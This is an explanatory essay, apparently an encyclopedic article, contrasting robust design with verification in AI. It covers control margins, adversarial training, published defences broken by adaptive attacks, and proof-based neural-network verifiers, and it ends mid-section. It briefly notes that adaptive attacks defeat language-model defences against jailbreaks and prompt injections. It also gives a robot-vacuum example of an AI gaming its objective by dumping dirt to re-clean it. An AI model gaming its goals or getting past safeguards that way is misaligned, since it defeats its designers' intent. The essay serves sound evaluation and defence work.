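# Verification and robustness: why checking an AI system before deployment is a separate step from designing it to be robust

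## What robustness and verification mean

Robustness and verification are engineering ideas much older than artificial intelligence, and AI safety researchers borrowed both. A robust system behaves as intended across a broad range of conditions, including inputs its builders never anticipated and inputs an attacker has prepared to make it fail. Verification means producing evidence that a finished system meets its requirements under stated conditions. Engineers design for robustness, for instance by adding spare strength or training a model on difficult cases, and then verify the result through proof, testing or simulation. A team can design a robust system and still have little evidence that it is robust. This is common in AI because the people who train a large model do not write its behaviour line by line and cannot determine it simply by inspecting the trained model.

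### The basic terms

Both ideas depend on a specification, which is a precise statement of the behaviour that people require of the system. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, repeats W. A. Hosier's 1961 warning, drawn from work on American military command computers, that it is easy to write a requirement nobody could ever show a program to meet. Hosier's example was "The program shall satisfactorily process all input traffic presented to it." No test could show that a program meets this requirement, because nobody has defined what counts as satisfactory. *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), a set of UC Irvine lecture slides for software students, gives a requirement that someone with a speedometer can check. The doors of a train must stay closed while it operates, and the criterion of success is that they lock and remain closed once the train reaches one mile per hour.

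A requirement can be checkable and still be wrong. Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the contractor TRW, distinguished verification from validation with two questions, which the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* traces to an article he wrote in 1984. In verification the engineer asks "am I building the product right?", and in validation, "am I building the right product?" For the train, verification means finding out whether the doors lock at one mile per hour. Validation means finding out whether one mile per hour is the right speed, since a passenger with a coat caught in the door could be hurt at half that speed. Boehm thought engineers owed their users both, and that a programmer who takes an arbitrary specification and writes a correct program for it has not done the whole job.

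The questions have lasted better than the formal definitions that went with them. In the UC Irvine slides' version of those definitions, validation means evaluating whether finished software meets its requirements, which is close to what most engineers now call verification. Current AI documents follow the questions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, includes both questions almost word for word in its glossary.

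Certification is a responsible body's decision that people may use the system, based on verification and whatever other evidence the body wants. Certifying a system does not make it more robust or add to the evidence about it.

Whether a system is robust depends on its intended behaviour, so the term has no meaning until someone has specified that behaviour. In *Trustworthy AI*, the computer scientist Jeannette Wing (2020) describes robustness as how sensitive a system's outcome is to a change in its input, and gives an example where insensitivity alone would be a fault. Given the same dented car, a program that recognises cars on the road should still recognise it as a car, while a program that inspects cars at the end of a production line should report the dent.

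### If φ, then ψ

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016; first printed in AI Magazine in 2015) gives the standard form of a verification result as "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ (phi), then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ (psi)". The requirements ψ are the specification. The operating assumptions φ are everything the result takes for granted about the surroundings, the inputs, the hardware and the users.

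Wing writes this in logical notation as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that the system M satisfies the property P in environment E. For a model that has learned from data, she writes D, M ⊨ P, where D is the data. She includes the data because engineers build such a model for some kinds of data and not for others. Whoever verifies the model has to specify which input streams the proof covers, since nobody wants to prove that a recruiting tool or a vision system works for every conceivable stream.

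Because the theorem is conditional, Russell and colleagues point out, a system can be proven correct and still disappoint in two ways. The assumption φ may be false in the real world, or the system may satisfy ψ and still behave badly because ψ was a poor description of what people wanted. Their example of the second is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

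They also allow for a mixture, in which the behaviour is harmful because the system still satisfies ψ after φ has failed. For example, train doors that stay locked above one mile per hour (ψ) are fine as long as nothing inside the carriage is on fire (φ). If a fire starts while the train is moving faster than that, the locked doors trap the passengers.

A faulty specification ψ is the only one of these problems that proof cannot rule out even in principle. A proof relates one formal statement to another, and nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check the specification against. Checking it is part of validation, which ultimately depends on judgement.

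The formula also gives a clean way to hold robustness and verification apart. Consider three sets of conditions:

- R, the conditions under which the system does in fact satisfy ψ;
- A, the conditions that the assumptions φ allow;
- W, the conditions that the system will actually meet in use.

A system's robustness depends on how far R, the set of situations in which it behaves well, extends, not on whether anyone has measured it. Verification is evidence that the system behaves well in every situation in A, or A ⊆ R. The user needs it to behave well in every situation it actually encounters, or W ⊆ R. That follows from A ⊆ R only if W ⊆ A also holds, and W ⊆ A is a claim about the world that work on the system alone cannot establish.

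Robustness is a property of a system, and verification is a reason to believe that a system has a property of that kind. A system can be robust even if nobody has reason to believe it is, and the reasons people do have can be weak or mistaken. A system may also withstand conditions far beyond those anyone has checked.

Robustness and verification are easiest to confuse when engineers make robustness part of ψ, the property to be proved. Wing, for example, chooses the property that a classifier withstands every alteration of its input up to a fixed size. When engineers prove this, people naturally say that they have "verified robustness". But the two are still distinct, because the proof only shows that the classifier already withstood those alterations.

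### Four lifts

A passenger lift illustrates these ideas with less notation. Under the European Union's *Directive 2014/33/EU* (2014), a lift that hangs from ropes or chains must have at least two independent ones, each with its own anchorage. The lift must not start normally when overloaded, and it must have a governor that guards against overspeed. These design rules make the lift more robust. For example, if one cable breaks, the car still hangs. A designer could go further and choose cables several times stronger than a rated load of 1,000 kg requires.

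None of that shows that this particular lift is sound, because a fitter may have botched an anchorage. So before the lift opens, an inspector from an approved body runs it empty and full, checks that the safety devices work when the power fails, then loads it with 1,250 kg, which is 1.25 times its rated load, and looks for distortion or damage. If there is none, the body issues a certificate. The load test is verification, and issuing the certificate is certification. In the formula, ψ is the property that the car holds its load and the safety devices work. The assumptions in φ include that nobody will put more in the car than the inspector did, and that the cables will stay in the condition the inspector found them in.

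On the evening before its inspection, this lift is robust but unverified. The inspection will give the owner grounds to believe the lift is safe, but it won't make the steel any stronger. An owner who opened the lift to passengers a day early would be reckless, even though nobody would be hurt.

The day after the inspection, the same lift is both robust and verified, which is the goal.

A lift with a single worn cable and no inspection is neither robust nor verified. It may carry people for years, and to passengers it feels exactly like a safe one. Its uneventful journeys are poor evidence of strength, because perhaps none of them brought it near its limit.

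A lift can pass its inspection without being robust. Suppose a lift has only one cable, which the European rules would forbid, and is just strong enough to hold the test load. The inspector puts 1,250 kg in the car, the car holds, and the inspector correctly records a pass. But the building is by the sea, salt air rusts the cable, and three years later the car falls with 900 kg aboard. The inspector's finding, that the car holds the load if the cable keeps its condition, remains true. The car fell because the actual conditions (W) had moved outside the assumed ones (A), and the lift had so little spare strength that the conditions it could withstand (R) did not extend beyond A.

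If the same salt had got into the shaft of the first lift, its two oversized cables would probably have held the car, even though the assumption would have been just as false. Robustness is largely meant for cases in which φ fails, though it covers only some of them. The owner of the lift by the sea could not have learned from the certificate which of the two lifts they had bought.

### Where the main schemes put the two ideas

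Researchers have classified AI safety problems in several ways, and verification has a different place in each.

Russell and colleagues treat verification as a branch of robustness. They want AI that is robust "in the sense that the benefits are guaranteed", and they list four areas of robustness research, one for each way a system may fail to perform as desired. Verification is about whether the builders built the system right, and validity, which Boehm called validation, is about whether they built the right system. Security covers manipulation by outsiders, and control covers what people can still do after finding that they built the system wrong. Russell and colleagues use "robust" for the whole goal, including both the property and the work of confirming it.

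*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, introduced a set of small simulated worlds for testing learning agents. It sorted the problems into two groups, robustness and specification, with no separate category for checking. Yet the worlds were themselves tools for checking, since each had a performance function, hidden from the agent, which the researchers used to measure whether the agent behaved as they intended. A year later, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini added a third category, assurance, in a DeepMind post that Vika (2018) announced in September 2018 in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*.

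The same three categories appear in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In the series, robustness means that a system continues to operate within safe limits in unfamiliar settings. Specification means matching the system's behaviour to its designer's intentions, and assurance means that human operators can easily analyse and understand the system. Verification fits best under assurance, though not perfectly, because someone still has to check a system that is easy to understand.

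*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the July 2026 successor to the 2025 agenda, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, with Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers. It orders system development as in classic safety engineering: specify the behaviour and validate the specification, design and build the system, then verify it. It places training a model to withstand attack under design, and robustness testing under verification, along with mathematical guarantees and attempts to understand a model's inner workings.

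One reference in the 2026 Singapore Consensus suggests why designing a robust system and verifying it are separate steps. In 2025 a public competition produced over 60,000 successful exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in commercial use. The design chapter cites the competition as a sign of how much designers still have to do, and the verification chapter cites it as an example of testing a system by attacking it by hand. The competition showed how strong the safeguards were without making them stronger. Designers can use the results to build better safeguards, which will also need checking.

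"Assurance" also has different meanings in different schemes. Both Singapore documents use it for the broad process of determining whether a system performs as intended, which includes specification, validation, design, implementation and verification. CSET uses it more narrowly, to mean ease of analysis. The 2025 edition acknowledges that authors in the field use "non-equivalent definitions" and does not claim that its own are better.

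Whatever labels are used, people want some behaviour from a system, and the system delivers it over some range of conditions and fails outside that range. People also have better or worse grounds for their opinion about where the range ends. Moving verification from one heading to another doesn't change whether a lift holds its load or whether anyone has tested it.

### Whether testing counts

Writers disagree about what "verified" means, and some reserve the word for proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a programme with three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world; a safety specification; and a verifier. The verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model plays the role of φ. Wing also uses the word narrowly, writing that testing and simulation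 "complement" verification.

A good argument for this usage is that a proof covers every case its assumptions allow, whereas tests check cases one at a time. When the possible cases are infinite or too numerous to test, a system that has passed a thousand tests may still fail the next one.

Engineers in other fields mostly use "verification" broadly. The UC Irvine slides list four methods of verification that industry accepts: test, analysis, demonstration and inspection. The glossary definition in the 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus includes "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees". Russell and colleagues use the word both strictly and broadly within a page. They introduce verification as the question of how to prove that a system has certain formal properties, and soon afterwards describe it as methods that yield "high confidence".

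In 1979, Boehm treated proof and testing under a single heading and reported evidence of the limits of both. In one comparison, researchers ran eight methods of testing and analysis on programs containing 28 errors. The best method found 18 and the worst found 2. Other researchers had found errors in a number of published proofs of programs, and Boehm concluded that formal verification offers "considerably less than a full guarantee". A proof therefore still needs checking, but a careful reader can find and fix its errors, whereas testing leaves a gap even when the testers do everything right.

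Under the narrow usage, only proof counts as verification, so hanging a weight in the lift did not verify it, because that is a test. Nobody could currently verify the overall behaviour of a leading AI model either. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, today's techniques for formal and quantitative guarantees cannot support strong assurances about how such systems behave. The narrow usage would also require another word for the checks that engineers and AI developers do carry out, which are often the only ones available. The broad usage, however, lets a developer call a system "verified" after an afternoon of testing. To avoid confusion, readers who see the word can ask what the specification was, which assumptions the result rests on, and what kind of evidence supports it.

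From here on, "verification" has the broad sense of producing evidence, by proof, testing, simulation or inspection, that a finished system meets its specification under stated operating assumptions. "Formal verification" means verification by mathematical proof.

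## Designing for robustness, and why the method does not certify the result

To make a system robust, a designer decides in advance which disturbances matter and builds it to tolerate them. Control engineers do this with mathematics, and machine-learning researchers do it with training. The best methods in both fields work, but they usually don't show how robust a particular system is.

### Stability margins

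An autopilot measures how far an aircraft has rolled and moves the control surfaces to bring it level. Its designer works from a mathematical model of the aircraft, and the model is always slightly wrong. The surfaces may push harder than the model predicts, or the correction may come late. If either error is large enough, each correction overshoots level and rolls the aircraft further the other way than the last one did.

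Engineers express the room for error as two margins. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the real response can differ from the modelled one while the loop stays stable. With a gain margin of 0.5 to 2, for example, the surfaces can push anywhere from half to twice as hard as expected. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, measured in degrees, where 360 degrees is one full cycle of the oscillation.

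One standard way to design such a controller is the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, which minimizes the integral over time of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. Here x is the system's state (for an aircraft, its roll angle, roll rate and so on) and u is the command to the control surfaces. The designer chooses how heavily to penalize deviation and effort by setting the weights Q and R. For a linear model, one rule of the form u = −Kx minimizes this integral, and a computer can find K.

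Every LQR has good stability margins, although its cost function doesn't include them. The gain margin runs from 1/2 to infinity, and the phase margin is at least 60 degrees. A complex number ℓ describes how a steady oscillation's size and timing change after one trip round the loop. The loop is on the edge of instability when ℓ = −1, because the oscillation then sustains itself. For an LQR, |1 + ℓ| ≥ 1 at every frequency, so ℓ never enters the circle of radius 1 around −1. Multiplying the gain by m moves the critical value of ℓ from −1 to −1/m, which stays inside that circle as long as m is more than 1/2. The same minimum distance gives a phase margin of at least 2 arcsin(1/2), which is 60 degrees.

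*Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026), a paper on aircraft that rock from side to side, illustrates the value of this theorem. A rival design had margins as large as the LQR's on the aircraft studied. But the theorem covers the LQR at every flight condition that a production design has to handle, so engineers don't need to work out its margins for each one.

So some design methods provide part of their own verification. But the LQR's margins hold only if the controller measures the whole state exactly.

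### Doyle's counterexample

Real controllers rarely have an exact reading of the full state. An aircraft has sensors for only some of its state, and the sensors are noisy, so the controller has to estimate the rest. When the model is linear and the noise follows a bell curve, the Kalman filter produces the best possible estimate. Engineers feed that estimate into the LQR's rule as though it were the true state, a combination called LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) control. Since the estimator and the control rule are each optimal, and so is their combination, it was natural to hope that LQG would keep the LQR's margins.

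Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, settled the matter with a counterexample. The abstract reads, in full, "There are none."

Doyle took a system with two state variables, one command and one noisy sensor. He let the real gain be m times the gain that the filter assumed, and derived two conditions that a stable loop must meet:

- 1 + (1 − m)df > 0
- d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

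Here f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ), where q is the weight the designer puts on deviation and σ is the assumed strength of the disturbances. The first condition requires m to be below 1 + 1/(df), and the second requires it to be above 1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df). As the designer increases q and σ, both limits approach 1, so an arbitrarily small error in either direction can make the loop unstable.

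With q and σ both equal to 1, the upper limit is about 1.056. An undated note from the Norwegian university NTNU, *doyle counterexample*, gives the full range as 0.92 to 1.06, while an LQR for the same system tolerates anything above 0.471. If σ rises to 10¹², the upper limit drops to about 1.0000002.

Doyle remarked that engineers often increased q or σ as a rule of thumb for making a design less sensitive. In his example, doing so made the controller more fragile. For another LQG design in the NTNU note, the same increase in σ instead widens the range from 0.908–1.08 to 0.474–167. Both controllers are optimal under their design assumptions, so engineers can't use optimality to tell which one is safe. They can tell by calculating the margins, and for a linear system that calculation is exact. Doyle concluded that LQG designers are "obliged to test their margins for each specific design".

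Nearly fifty years of work since then have qualified this result but not overturned it. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that an LQG controller stays stable if the errors in its model are small enough, but how small depends on the system. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) studies a digital version of Doyle's example, in which the controller acts ten times a second, and finds a gain margin of 0.9802 to 1.0007. It also lists methods for recovering the lost margin.

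The problem still occurs in practice. LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, needs controllers that keep its optics aligned while adding as little noise as possible. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026), every LQG controller that beat the existing hand-tuned one on both performance measures had a poor phase margin. The paper therefore adds an H∞ bound to the LQG design to limit how much the loop can amplify any disturbance. The designers knew they needed the bound because they had calculated the margins of the controllers without it.

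### Adversarial training

Nobody can calculate the margins of a large neural network so easily. The best-known failures of image classifiers are adversarial examples, images that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that the classifier gets them wrong. Adversarial training is the design method that has held up best against them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form:

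min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In this formula, x is an image and y is its correct label. The network's adjustable numbers are θ, and δ is an alteration from the permitted set S. The loss L is large when the network gets the altered image wrong, and E is the average over images. The designer wants the θ that gives the lowest average loss when each image receives its worst permitted alteration.

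Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for the inner maximum, which is what an attacker tries to find. The search starts from a random point close to the image and calculates which way each pixel should change to raise the loss. It takes a small step in that direction, moves any pixel outside S back to the edge, and repeats. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, S allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the search took seven steps of size 2.

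For the outer minimum, the training program adjusts θ as in ordinary training, but to reduce the loss on the altered images that the search found. The search then begins again on the adjusted network.

If ρ(θ) were close to zero, hardly any permitted alteration could fool the network, and this is the sense in which Mądry and colleagues speak of a guarantee. But nobody knows ρ(θ). The search stops at some alteration δ̂, which may or may not be the worst in S, and by the definition of a maximum

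L(θ, x + δ̂, y) ≤ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y).

The loss measured during training is therefore only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. It can fall because the network has become more robust, or because its worst-case inputs have become harder to find. The outer update uses only the loss at the points found, so it does not distinguish between these outcomes and can push θ toward either.

Mądry and colleagues saw the second of these happen when they trained networks against a crude one-step search and allowed large alterations. The networks learned to handle the narrow range of images that this search produced, but they had no resistance to PGD.

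An attack can find only failures that exist, so empirical robust accuracy may be higher than the true figure but never lower, whereas certified accuracy is never higher than the true figure. One of Mądry's CIFAR-10 networks classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. With more search effort, the same network's accuracy under attack fell from 56.1% against the one-step attack to 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

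Mądry and colleagues had reason to think that PGD comes close to the true maximum loss. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset, and the searches ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. But they acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss, and they invited other researchers to attack their networks.

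### Defences that later attacks broke

Most other defences have fared worse. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. All nine were meant to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. Attacks like PGD need the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If a defence breaks up the gradient, hides it with randomness or makes it vanish, the attack fails to find adversarial examples that still exist. Athalye and colleagues built substitutes for these gradients and defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

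One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turned each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros, like mercury rising up a tube. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues smoothed out the encoding's steps when calculating the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. In the designers' own tests, images made to fool a different network had already brought accuracy down to 67%. An attacker who can see inside the network should do at least as well as one who cannot, so the 80% must have come from a weak attack.

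Another of the seven defenses randomly resized and padded every image. Its designers said that attacking all the random patterns at once was "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues attacked it by averaging the gradient over the patterns, which cut its accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

Both defences whose claims survived were forms of adversarial training. One survived partly because its designers had already attacked it hard, and so claimed only about 16%.

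In 2017 researchers tested almost no new defences with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks built with knowledge of the defence, but by 2020 they tested nearly all of them this way. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then picked thirteen recent defences and got past every one, even though the designers of almost all thirteen had run adaptive attacks of their own. Tramèr and colleagues picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result is not a failure rate for the field, and they did not claim that the underlying techniques have no merit.

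The most striking case was k-Winners-Take-All, a network that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image then make the loss jump, which ruins the gradient, as the designers intended. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy for the version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near each image, which revealed the overall slope beneath the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%, lower than with adversarial training alone.

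A second defence flagged images whose classification was unusually sensitive to added noise, and its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues then altered images so that their scores inside the network matched those of an unaltered image from another class. The detector flagged none of these, although it did flag some unaltered images.

These attacks required experts to study each defence individually. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, instead combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no adjustment, and ran it on 49 models without random components. Robust accuracy was below the published figure for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8 of those. The exception's designers had attacked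 their own model from 180 different starting points, and their figure was within 0.03 points of Croce and Hein's. Nine other models, which used randomness, all scored below their published figures too.

The drop was modest for most of the 49, so most of the original evaluations were only somewhat optimistic, but some defences failed outright. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim that a model that passes it is safe.

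*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks get past language models' defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Jailbreaks are prompts that lead a model to break its rules, and prompt injections are hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads.

### Why designers overrate their own defences

Most of these designers did test their work, and Croce and Hein observed that even researchers who tried to follow the published testing guidelines sometimes tested incorrectly, so carelessness alone does not explain these failures.

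Another explanation is that the defence and the test often come from the same idea. The designers of k-Winners-Take-All wrongly assumed that attacks using gradients are always stronger than attacks that only query the network. If that were true, ruining the gradient would be a good defence, and surviving gradient attacks would be good evidence that it worked. Because the design and the test both depended on this assumption, the test could not expose the mistake. Similarly, images produced by the usual attacks do respond oddly to noise, and the noise detector's designers tested it mainly on images of that kind.

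There is also a selection effect, even when designers have no mistaken beliefs. When they find an attack that works, they fix the defence or abandon it. A published defence therefore withstands every attack its designers thought of, whether or not it is robust, so outsiders learn little from that result. A test the designers have not seen avoids this problem.

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker has to demonstrate only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. One successful attack disproves the claim of robustness, at least for that image. But an attack can fail either because there was nothing to find or because it searched badly, and the accuracy figure is the same in both cases.

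Researchers can guard against weak attacks by testing the attack as well as the defence. Athalye and colleagues suggest several checks. An attack that may change the image without limit should succeed every time, and if it doesn't, it is faulty. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient search missed. Mądry and colleagues applied similar reasoning to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy with permitted changes of 0.7 per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Changes of up to 0.5 are enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey, which leaves a classifier nothing to tell them apart. The reported accuracy was therefore that high only because the attack was weak. Checks like these can expose bad tests, but an attack that passes them all may still have missed adversarial examples.

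### How far robust design has come

Robust design has made real progress, so one could reasonably call this history too gloomy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by the lowest robust accuracy credibly measured for each, using AutoAttack and adaptive attacks that complement it. In the copy dated 2 April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model scored 73.71% against alterations of up to 8 in each pixel value, and 93.68% on unaltered images. The network that Mądry's group trained had a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and a network with ordinary training had zero. The leading model used adversarial training with an additional 300 million synthetic images.

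Adversarial training has also held up well against later attacks. AutoAttack lowered the Mądry network's accuracy under attack by only three percentage points from the 47.04% that Croce and Hein list as its published figure, and RobustBench still lists the result they obtained in 2020. Years of public attacks are better evidence of robustness than any test its designers could have run in private. This evidence doesn't prove that the network is robust, but it would be unreasonable to distrust the network as much as k-Winners-Take-All.

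An imperfect defence may still help by raising the effort an attacker needs, since plenty of real attackers give up. Athalye and colleagues reject one version of this argument. They say that if two defences are equally robust but one takes a second to break and the other takes ten, the second is not more robust. That is right for claims about whether adversarial examples exist, which is the kind of claim the defences' designers had made, but it understates how much effort matters in practice. A designer who makes the argument from effort would still need evidence about effort, and there is some reason for caution there too. Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known tools, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried.

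Progress has also been uneven. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the best model on RobustBench scored 42.66% in early April 2026. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says that adversarial training still holds up in tests but scales poorly to larger models, reduces accuracy on ordinary images, and does not carry over from one type of attack to another.

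Anyone who trains a classifier this way has good reason to expect it to be more robust than one with ordinary training, but they still have to test that particular network to find out how robust it is. MeanSparse, the second entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, adds a component to the leading network. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to the new component cut the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the leading network's own score.

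## Proving that a finished system meets its specification

Programs can now prove that some neural networks have specific properties, which a failed attack cannot do. These networks are small compared with leading AI models.

### What a verifier takes in and returns

A verifier for neural networks takes a finished network, a region of inputs, and a property the output should have. The region might contain every image that differs from a certain photograph of a cat by at most 8 in each pixel value. The property might be that the network scores "cat" above every other label. In the formula "if φ, then ψ", the region is part of φ and the property is ψ.

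The verifier looks for an input in the region that breaks the property, and it returns one of three answers:

- "proved", meaning that the region contains no such input;
- "counterexample", together with an input that breaks the property;
- "unknown", meaning that the verifier ran out of time or that its method was too coarse to decide.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A "proved" result is harder to check because it depends on the verifier's whole calculation. An "unknown" result means the verifier could not determine whether the network has the property.

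A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" for a network that breaks the property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves a true property or finds a counterexample to a false one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound.

An unsound verifier can still be useful for finding faults. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, include an entry called SobolBox, which samples many inputs and then searches near the most extreme outputs. If it finds an output that breaks the property, that counterexample is as good as another verifier's. If it finds none, it reports that the property holds. Its author calls these reports "high-confidence but unsound" because the search may have missed a violation.

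### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the specification requires y to be at most 1.5.

The simplest method of verification carries a range of values through the network, one layer at a time. Since x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are both between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2. The upper limit of 2 is above 1.5, so the method can't prove that the network meets its specification. It also gives no counterexample, because there may be no input that produces an output of 2, so the result is "unknown".

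The method is too coarse because it treats the hidden units as independent. They can't both equal 1, since one needs x = 1 and the other needs x = −1. Splitting the region at zero takes care of this:

- If x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1 and ReLU(−x) is 0, so y is at most 1.
- If x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is between 0 and 1, so y is again at most 1.

These cases cover the whole region, so y never exceeds 1 and the requirement holds. The proof added evidence that the network meets the requirement, but did not change the network, which already met it.

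If the specification had required y to be at most 0.8, splitting could not have proved it, because running the network on x = 1 gives y = 1, a counterexample. Practical verifiers usually run an attack such as PGD before attempting a proof, because the attack takes little compute and may find a counterexample, which would show that the network violates the specification.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

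Checking the small network by splitting took two cases. A network with n hidden units may need 2ⁿ, because each unit can be active (passing its input on) or inactive (returning zero). For 300 units, that is about 10⁹⁰ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed how to avoid checking most of them. Earlier verifiers designed for neural networks had handled only very small networks, such as those with a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden units.

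Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of finding values that satisfy a set of linear equations and limits. It gives each hidden unit two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output variable to differ from what the unit would compute from the input. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with the same two-unit network, asking whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1.

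Reluplex starts with every value at zero. The output y is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. The hidden units' outputs must add up to y, so it raises the first unit's output to 0.5. That unit's input is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5. This forces x to be 0.5, which makes the second unit's input −0.5 and leaves its output at 0, as the rule requires. Every equation now holds, so x = 0.5 is an answer, which Reluplex found without splitting.

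On larger networks, Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing it five times without lasting success. It also tightens the limits on each variable as it runs, which often shows that a unit must be always active or always inactive throughout the region. Katz and colleagues often found that once they had split on about 10% of the units, the limits determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

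Reluplex was tested on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft. The system chooses between "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, possibly too much for the hardware that regulators certify for aircraft. An array of 45 neural networks, each with 300 hidden units, could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network accepts a continuous range of inputs, so simulation can't rule out faults at inputs that weren't tried.

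Reluplex proved that none of the 42 networks tested would advise "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. It was also used to check a property about distant and slower aircraft on 45 networks. It proved this property for 41 of them, in about 110 hours of computing in total, and ran out of time on the other four.

One network was supposed to advise "weak left" again or "clear of conflict" if its previous advice was "weak left" and the vertical separation was large. Reluplex found a counterexample, an input for which the network gave different advice. Simulations had already shown this disagreement with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

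Another set of counterexamples showed a problem with the specification. Katz and colleagues had required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. Reluplex found that 35 of the 36 networks tested broke this rule. However, the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, and the behaviour proved acceptable. The verification was correct, but people still had to decide whether to change the network or the requirement.

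Reluplex took longer to check larger regions around an input. For one input, it needed 6 seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 in each input value would not alter the advice, and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. In the worst case, the time required by every known method grows explosively with the size of the network, and most computer scientists doubt that any method can avoid this.

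Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the solver has to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause is true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU unit is enough to evaluate a clause with three entries:

1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 if none is. The network adds the results for all n clauses, and the verifier has to decide whether the total can reach n. Extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. Any input that makes the total reach n solves the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

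This result is about the worst case. Networks trained for practical tasks are not built to encode logic problems, and a verifier may handle many of them quickly. But nobody can guarantee in advance that it will finish in a reasonable time on the next one.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The strongest current verifiers replace ranges with straight lines. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, which joins its two end points. For the small network this gives

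ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

When the verifier adds the lines, the x terms cancel and leave y ≤ 1. This proves the requirement without splitting, because the lines preserve how both units depend on the same x.

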